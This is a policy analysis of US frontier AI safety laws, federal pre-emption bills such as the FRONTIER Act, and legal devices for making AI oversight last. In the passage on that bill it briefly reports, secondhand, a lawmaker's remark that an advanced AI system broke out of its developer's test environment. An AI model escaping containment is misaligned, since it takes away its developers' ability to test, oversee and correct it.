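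The split within the industry made the bill much easier to pass. Contrary to the theory of concentrated costs, two of the companies that will pay for the audits endorsed the bill, leaving groups with less at stake to oppose it.

The audit clause has two weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor could face some of the pressure that Boeing's employees felt when they certified its aircraft. A developer can also pass the audit with a poor plan. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped draft the bill, said that a developer could do everything in its plan and still release a risky model.

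### The four texts compared

The table shows SB 1047 as it stood in June 2024 and the three laws as they stand in December 2026. All three laws also require developers to tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
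| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, safeguards, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety plan, publish a report on each new model, send the state a summary of risks from internal use (normally every three months), protect whistleblowers | California's plan, reports and summaries, plus registration | California's plan, reports and whistleblower protection, plus registration; the safety plan is due from 2028 |
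| Independent audit | Certificate before release, from 2028 | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, to a new state division | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fines | 10 percent of the model's development cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
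| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, helped by the new office | Attorney general |

The fines shrank more than any other provision. For a model that cost $200 million to develop, excluding staff, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a second. The new maximums are trivial for a company with revenue in the billions, so these laws will rely more on embarrassment and court orders to comply than on fines.

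All three laws protect the public only from disasters above a certain size. The plans that California and New York require, for instance, must address risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. This scope is much narrower than that of the EU's high-risk duties or Colorado's law.

### Do only existing industry practices become law?

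Some evidence suggests that legislators require only what AI companies already do. New York lets a developer use the "system card" it publishes with a new model as its transparency report, if the card has the required items. The larger companies had also published safety plans before any state required one. Duties that would have changed company practice, such as withholding an unsafe model or checking the identity of customers who rent huge amounts of computing power, disappeared after SB 1047.

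But similarity to existing practice did not get SB 1047 enacted, even though its supporters stressed how much of it companies already claimed to do. It also does not explain several duties that did pass. No developer had been sending California or New York quarterly summaries of its internal risks, or paying for New York's new oversight office. Audits were the duty furthest ahead of industry practice. In July 2025 a California committee thought that auditors would need until 2030 to get ready, but a year later Illinois gave them until 2028.

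Who decides what counts as safe enough is a better predictor of which provisions pass. Under every provision that passed, the developer sets its own limits, and the state can punish it for ignoring them, hiding an incident or lying. The ban on unsafe releases would have let the attorney general and the courts judge the model itself, and both California and New York dropped it. Illinois could restore audits because it ties them to the developer's own plan. SB 1047's auditors would also have had to certify that a developer had put reasonable safeguards in place.

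This evidence comes from only four bills, all from states with Democratic governors and legislatures, so a different kind of provision could still pass elsewhere. The laws do have some effect, since they turn a voluntary promise that a company could once abandon quietly into a legal duty. The company can still weaken its plan, but it has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This gives companies a reason to write vague plans, so New York's extra wording about describing measures in detail could matter more than its length suggests.

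Early versions of a 2026 Virginia bill would have set up a licensing system for independent verifiers of AI systems, but the enacted law only requires a legislative commission to study the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Studies commonly let a bill's sponsor claim progress when there aren't enough votes to impose a duty.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

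In 2025 Republicans in Congress, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, pushed for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. It would have covered almost any state law that limited AI models or automated decisions, without putting any federal duty in its place. Its backers offered to cut the moratorium to five years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

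That November, House Republican leaders considered attaching pre-emption to the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the idea. That attempt also failed. On December 11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the executive branch to pursue pre-emption as far as it could without Congress.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one uses indirect pressure. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states, and within five months the task force had joined the case against Colorado. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband grant program. It directed the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to state when federal law overrides state rules that make AI models alter truthful output. Courts can reject the commission's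 interpretation, and it would hardly affect the frontier laws, because requirements for audits and incident reports do not regulate what a model produces. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless considers the California and New York laws likely targets for a federal challenge.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws on AI development. It would need 60 votes in the Senate, and so Democratic support, unless Congress again tried to use the budget process.

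### Federal duties in exchange for pre-emption

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. To win Democratic votes, the draft would also give large developers federal duties that closely followed the state laws. Every six months, these developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions were adequate. This is a harder test than the one in Illinois, which covers only whether a developer has complied.

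Like the pre-emption, the reporting and verification duties would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Companies would have wanted to renew the pre-emption and safety groups the duties, so each side would have needed the other's support. If renewal had failed, the states would have had to rebuild their own systems from nothing. The draft would have given developers 15 days to report an incident, the same as California but longer than some other states allow. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little.

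The sponsors revised the draft and introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party. One of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty:

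- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly compliance audit.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must in addition keep a licensed verifier that assesses its precautions continuously.

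The federal bill's spending test would restore part of what the RAISE Act's sponsors lost. A company that spends $2 billion on development and earns $100 million is exempt from the main duties in all three states, but the bill would require it to be audited.

The bill's verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they found an imminent danger, they would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model for up to 90 days at a time. The bill goes further than any state law, and it addresses Wisor's criticism that auditors check only the developer's own plan. But the EPA struggled to weigh benefits against risks in this way under the 1976 chemicals law. Developers expect enormous benefits from AI, so a verifier who accepted their estimates could justify almost any risk.

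In exchange for these duties, Section 9 of the bill would pre-empt some state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the section's targets, but the word "new" could be read to spare existing laws. States would keep general laws, protections for minors and rules on how people use AI. Their attorneys general could also choose to enforce the federal duties, so the Justice Department could not block enforcement just by declining to act.

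The revision won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Groups that promote or sell audits have a direct interest in keeping audit requirements, whereas no group had a comparable interest in keeping a ban on unsafe releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to the pre-emption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September.

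On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won a majority in the House, Trahan published a revised summary that turned Section 9 into a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. By the end of November she had not released the full text.

### A floor or a ceiling for audits

The choice between a federal ceiling and a federal floor matters most if the federal system works badly. The FRONTIER Act gives a new official in the Commerce Department 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers. If that official is late, the largest developers will have nobody licensed to assess them, and Illinois's yearly audits would continue only under a floor. The official could also raise the thresholds for coverage by rule, while the summary mentions no power to lower them. The law could therefore cover fewer companies as training becomes cheaper, and under a ceiling the states could not regulate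 the companies it no longer covered.

Industry argues that under a federal floor, companies would still have to follow several laws at once. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions. The estimate is poor evidence against the frontier laws because those laws bind only a handful of developers and do not restrict the businesses that adopt AI. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and most had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

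A better argument for a federal ceiling is that auditing the same company under three states' rules would waste money without making anyone safer. So far the problem is hypothetical, because only Illinois requires an audit and the three laws share most of their definitions.

Congress has answered this question differently for older technologies. The 1966 car safety law set a ceiling, so a state cannot set its own standard for a feature that a federal standard covers. The Clean Water Act set a floor that states can exceed. The difference probably reflects what each law regulates. Carmakers sell the same product everywhere and can object to making 50 versions of it, while a factory that pollutes a river stays in one state. AI models are much more like cars, which favors a ceiling if Congress ever passes a frontier law.

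The closest precedent for this bargain is the 2016 chemicals law, in which industry accepted a stronger EPA in exchange for pre-emption. Congress let states keep their older restrictions. A similar AI law could let California, New York and Illinois keep their present laws while barring other states from copying them, and the word "new" in Section 9 would allow much the same result. The precedent is less encouraging for supporters of audits, because the pre-emption that industry won has proved more reliable than the stronger regulation the public was meant to get.

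Congress has also overridden state rules without replacing them, as it did with a little-noticed clause on health plans in the 1974 pension law. By contrast, many opponents, including state legislators and governors of both parties, were watching for the AI moratorium, and it was rejected almost unanimously. State laws are therefore most at risk from a clause in a long must-pass bill that legislators have little time to read.

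A compromise in the next Congress will be difficult. Trahan, who will be in the majority, now wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, while the White House wants a light national standard and the president can veto anything else. The FRONTIER Act lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028. Developers will have spent little on them before then, and Congress or the Illinois legislature could remove the requirement before any auditor has published a report.

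## Legal devices for making AI oversight last

Illinois legislators could not have protected their audit requirement by adding a sentence that forbade its repeal. One legislature cannot bind the next, and when two statutes conflict, courts apply the later one. In 1879 the US Supreme Court let Ohio legislators move a county seat from the town of Canfield, even though an earlier law had "permanently established" it there. Supporters of a safety provision can only make repeal slow, expensive or unattractive.

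### The rule against binding successors

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002) that the rule against one legislature binding its successors has no good justification. They define an entrenching law as an ordinary law with an added clause that restricts its repeal. Their example is a ban on bicycles in a park, with a clause requiring a two-thirds vote in both chambers to repeal either the ban or the clause itself. If the clause did not cover itself, a bare majority could repeal the clause and then the ban.

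Congress may include a sunset clause in a law, so that it expires on a fixed date unless later members vote to renew it. Posner and Vermeule see no reason to allow this but forbid entrenchment, which prevents later members from repealing a law by voting. They add that some policies need more stability than ordinary law provides. For instance, lenders might charge a government less interest if a bare majority could not cancel its debts.

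The comparison with sunset clauses is limited because a later majority can pass an expired law again, but a bare majority cannot override a two-thirds clause. Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce such clauses, so a clause might work only if later legislators chose to obey it. Other scholars argue that the Constitution's original meaning forbids entrenchment, and the traditional rule against it still stands.

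Congress could evade even an enforceable ban on repeal. For example, it could keep a law against bicycles in parks but order the park police to ignore cyclists. Posner and Vermeule trust legal interpreters to recognize such evasions. But a ban on repeal would not have helped the 1976 chemicals law, which barely protected anyone for 40 years even though its text stayed in place.

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes formal entrenchment, a legal barrier to change, from functional entrenchment, which makes change politically difficult. Drafters of AI laws can use only functional entrenchment.

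### Sunset clauses

Legislators usually add a sunset clause to win over colleagues who doubt a law, but a single determined opponent can then block its renewal.

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required high-risk chemical plants to follow security plans, admit inspectors and screen staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. Congress authorized the program in 2006 and had to renew it every few years, according to the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program for two years. A motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate just before a recess, and the program expired on July 28, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

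Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported that one senator, Rand Paul of Kentucky, objected to renewing the chemical security program. He argued that such rules favor big businesses by keeping new competitors out, much as Stigler's theory of regulation predicts. Industry did want to keep the program, but that may also be because plant owners have good reason to fear an attack.

Three years later, the program is still gone. Plants cannot search the watchlist themselves, and GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) reports that losing the screening has been their most significant security challenge. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that ran the program, had been checking about 9,000 names a month. At that rate, roughly 360,000 names would have gone unchecked by December 2026. The agency's staff for the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, so Congress would now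 have to rebuild the program as well as renew it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. It benefits business, imposes no safety duty, and had a ten-year sunset. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, during a government shutdown, took effect again on November 12, and lapsed for several days after January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A stopgap spending law then extended it from September to December 11, 2026, when the EPA's chemical fees also expire, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

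In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law into the annual defense bill. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version includes the renewal and the Senate version does not. Senator Paul is again the obstacle. He now chairs the committee responsible for the law, and he wants a provision to stop the government from pressing social media companies to remove posts. When Democrats take over the Senate in January, Paul will lose the chair and return to the minority party, where he was in 2023, but he will still be able to object.

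The lapses seem to have done limited harm. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Congress also made the February renewal retroactive, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Retroactive renewal can restore a legal protection, but it cannot make up for chemical plant inspections missed during a lapse.

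Both laws had wide support, so popularity does little to protect a law against a sunset clause. These clauses would do less damage if drafters attached them only to the provisions industry wants. If the June 2026 draft of the federal AI bill had put an expiry date only on pre-emption, companies would have had to find the votes to renew it, although they would probably have resisted such a deal from the start.

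### Independent agencies

For most of the past century, Congress shielded some regulatory agencies from the president by putting them under commissions. Commissioners served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the firing of one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision. The majority reasoned that the FTC uses executive powers when it writes binding rules and sues companies, and that anyone who uses such powers must answer to the president. It added that agencies free from presidential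 control often become more obedient to Congress, which would make them no safer from coalitional drift.

The ruling probably covers other commissions with similar powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. It did not settle the Federal Reserve's position, and in a separate decision the same day the Court did not let the president remove a Fed governor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

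Congress could still create an AI safety commission, but a new president could replace its members at once. This matters less for AI than it might have, because none of the main AI laws or bills relies on such a commission. The FRONTIER Act would put its licensing official inside the Commerce Department. Lewis's data also suggested that an agency's structure gives it little protection against a hostile majority. The ruling interprets the federal Constitution, so states can still give their own AI regulators fixed terms if their constitutions allow it.

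### Money outside the yearly budget

A regulator with its own income does not have to ask legislators for money every year. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of yearly appropriations. In February 2025 its acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5 percent. Independent funding protects a regulator from neglect in the yearly budget, but not from a hostile director or a majority willing to amend the law.

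Fees on the regulated companies will fund New York's AI office. Such fees have the same weaknesses, and they also give the companies grounds to demand faster or gentler treatment. If the fees expire unless renewed, as the EPA's do, companies can press those demands at every renewal.

### Fines that fall to zero

The 2025 law that cut the bureau's cap also reduced the fine for missing federal fuel-economy standards to $0.00, but left the duty to meet the standards in place. Congress created the standards in 1975, and a carmaker whose fleet fell short owed a fine for each tenth of a mile per gallon on each car. The rate had reached $17 before the change. A company that missed by two miles per gallon on a million cars would have owed $340 million (20 × $17 × 1,000,000).

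Fuel economy is not mainly a safety matter, but Congress could do the same to any duty backed by fines. The 2025 law went through the budget process, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority if its provisions change spending or revenue, as cutting fines does. Repealing the standards themselves would have been much harder to fit into such a bill, and outside one it would have needed 60 votes. Congress did something similar in 2017, when it cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero but left the requirement to have insurance in place.

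The fuel-economy case also weakens the idea that companies that have invested in a rule will protect it. Carmakers that beat the standard could sell credits to those that missed it, and ending the fines made those credits almost worthless. Tesla and other credit sellers had an interest in keeping the fines but could not save them.

A penalty that blocks sales is harder to cancel through a budget bill than a fine. An airline cannot fly a new aircraft without a certificate, even if lawmakers cut the fines, and the EU can restrict access to an AI model as well as fine its provider. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on fines and court orders, so a state legislature could weaken them considerably just by lowering the fines.

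### Private lawsuits

If people can sue a company themselves, enforcement continues when officials lose interest. Illinois and Texas have similar laws on fingerprints and face scans, which allow a rough comparison. Illinois's 2008 law lets individuals sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, and the first lawsuit under it came in 2022, more than a decade after it took effect. Meta, which owns Facebook, settled that lawsuit for $1.4 billion, so public enforcement can be severe once it starts.

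Lawsuits also create determined opponents. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company broke the law each time it scanned an employee's finger without consent. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion. The next year the legislature amended the law so that repeated scans of one person count as a single violation. The amendment kept the duty to get consent but removed most of the potential damages.

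A private right to sue fits laws like Colorado's better than it fits the frontier AI laws. A rejected job applicant has a reason to sue, but nobody has a comparable claim when a developer skips a safety test and no accident follows. Colorado nevertheless left enforcement of its new law to the attorney general.

### Thresholds that update themselves

A fixed number in a statute becomes outdated unless somebody changes it, so legislators can tie it to a measure that changes over time, such as inflation. A 2015 law made federal agencies adjust their fines for inflation, and the fuel-economy fine was due to rise from $5.50 to $14. The first Trump administration twice tried to stop the increase, and a federal appeals court ruled against it both times. The automatic adjustment survived the agency's opposition, but Congress set the fine to zero five years after the second ruling.

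Indexing is harder for AI because computing power has no equivalent of a consumer price index. If the cost of computing falls by 30 percent a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in five years (100 × 0.7⁵), so a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would gradually cover smaller companies. Better training methods would also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so some dangerous models would fall below the threshold. A formula that corrected for one problem could make the other worse, because the first requires a higher threshold and the second a lower one.

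The EU lets the Commission change its threshold without new legislation. California requires a state agency to recommend new definitions every year, but legislators must still adopt them. A third approach would be a relative threshold that covers, for example, the ten developers that use the most computing power in a year. This would keep the law from covering too many companies or too few to matter, though the eleventh developer might also have a dangerous model.

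### Auditors and insurers as a lobby

Firms that sell AI audits are likely to defend an audit requirement, and the closest precedent is in accounting. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress in 2002 required outside auditors to examine the financial controls of publicly traded companies. Regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement for small companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. In 2012 Congress also exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, but large companies must still comply.

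Accounting firms earn steady fees from the rule, but it is hard to tell how much their support helped it last, since investors also supported it and people remembered Enron. The exemptions probably better show what could happen to AI audits. Legislators exempted the companies with the strongest case that the rule overburdened them and kept it for the rest. A similar exemption for AI developers would do little harm if the most dangerous models came only from the largest ones.

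AI auditors will be a weaker lobby than accountants at first, because they have only a handful of customers. Those customers also choose and pay them, so the auditors have a stronger interest in keeping audits compulsory than in making them strict. Insurers have better incentives, since a safer product means fewer claims, which is why State Farm went to court to save the airbag rule. But an insurer gains from AI safety only if it has to pay for the damage, so a law would first have to make developers liable and perhaps require them to carry insurance.

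### Promises without a statute

Agreements between companies and the White House are quicker than any of these devices. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

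Under the accord, companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so early audits may examine little more than what each company has chosen to do. No statute punishes a company that misses the hiring deadline. The FTC might treat a broken promise to hire an auditor as deceptive, but the president can now dismiss any commissioner who pursues such a case against the administration's wishes.

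Executive commitments also end easily when the presidency changes hands. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months later. Even if it ended, the accord could still lower the cost of complying with a later audit law, because companies that had hired auditors and opened their records would already have paid part of that cost, much as carmakers had with airbags by 1991.

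Companies can also rewrite their own safety policies at any time, though state frontier laws make large developers publish the changes. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic's 2026 revision made its promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards depend partly on what its competitors do. There is a reasonable argument for both changes, since one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals press ahead, but they also make the promises weaker as competition increases.

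### The case against lock-in

All of this assumes that the provision deserves to last. An early rule may be wrong, and AI changes much faster than legislation. If the EU's 2021 draft, written before ChatGPT, had been very difficult to amend, the Act would have left out general-purpose AI models, which many people now consider its most important subject.

*Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (Gilbert 2017) describes a less obvious cost of entrenchment. Suppose a tax stands at 1 percent, and three legislators would prefer 2, 10 and 20 percent. By majority vote they could raise it to 10. If they must all agree, they can raise it only to 2, because the first legislator will refuse anything much higher. Now suppose each legislator's preferred rate rises by one point. They can raise the tax to 3 percent, but two of the three still think that is far too low, so the law keeps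 changing without catching up with what most of them want.

AI oversight could easily follow this pattern. If the public wants stricter rules each time models become more capable, a weak first law that is hard to amend will be strengthened only in small steps and will lag behind what the public wants. Safety advocates may therefore lose more from entrenchment than industry does, and Gilbert warns that special interests have a stronger incentive to entrench favorable provisions than people realize. The clauses of the 1976 chemicals law that lasted 40 years were largely the ones that constrained the EPA.

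The objection applies mostly to a law's technical content. A duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours and an auditor's right to see a company's records do not depend on how models work, but a computing-power threshold and a list of required tests do. Even numerical limits, which are easy to enforce, can remain in force after the reasons for them no longer hold, as many scientists think has happened with Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research.

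### Fixed duties with adjustable details

The usual compromise puts the duty in the statute and lets an agency or a standards body adjust the details. Its weakness is that a duty that depends on those details may be delayed or never start. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the details were not ready.

In 1984 Congress banned companies from burying untreated hazardous waste, starting on certain dates, unless EPA had first issued treatment standards. Lawyers call such a default a hammer. Because delay would have left companies facing a ban, they needed the agency to finish. EPA issued the last major group of standards in May 1990, on the final deadline.

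A ratchet lets an agency tighten a standard but not loosen it. US law has one for the energy efficiency of household appliances, and in 2004 a federal appeals court relied on it to stop the Bush administration from weakening a standard for air conditioners. If the agency sets a standard too high, however, only Congress can correct the mistake. The ratchet doesn't bind Congress, which overturned several recent efficiency rules in 2025.

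Military base closures offer another model, which Posner and Vermeule cite as a weak form of entrenchment. Members of Congress agreed that some bases had to close but expected to fight for their own. They let an independent commission choose, and its list took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. All five rounds from 1988 to 2005 went through. A panel of experts could propose new AI thresholds each year on the same terms, so the law would be updated even if Congress did nothing. But Congress would have to keep the panel going, and it has not authorized a round of base closures since 2005.

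A hammer provision in the FRONTIER Act could require the largest developers to undergo Illinois-style audits until the Commerce Department finishes its rules for licensing verifiers. This default would have to be strict enough that developers wanted the rules finished, but not so strict that Congress suspended it, as it did when railroads threatened to stop running trains.
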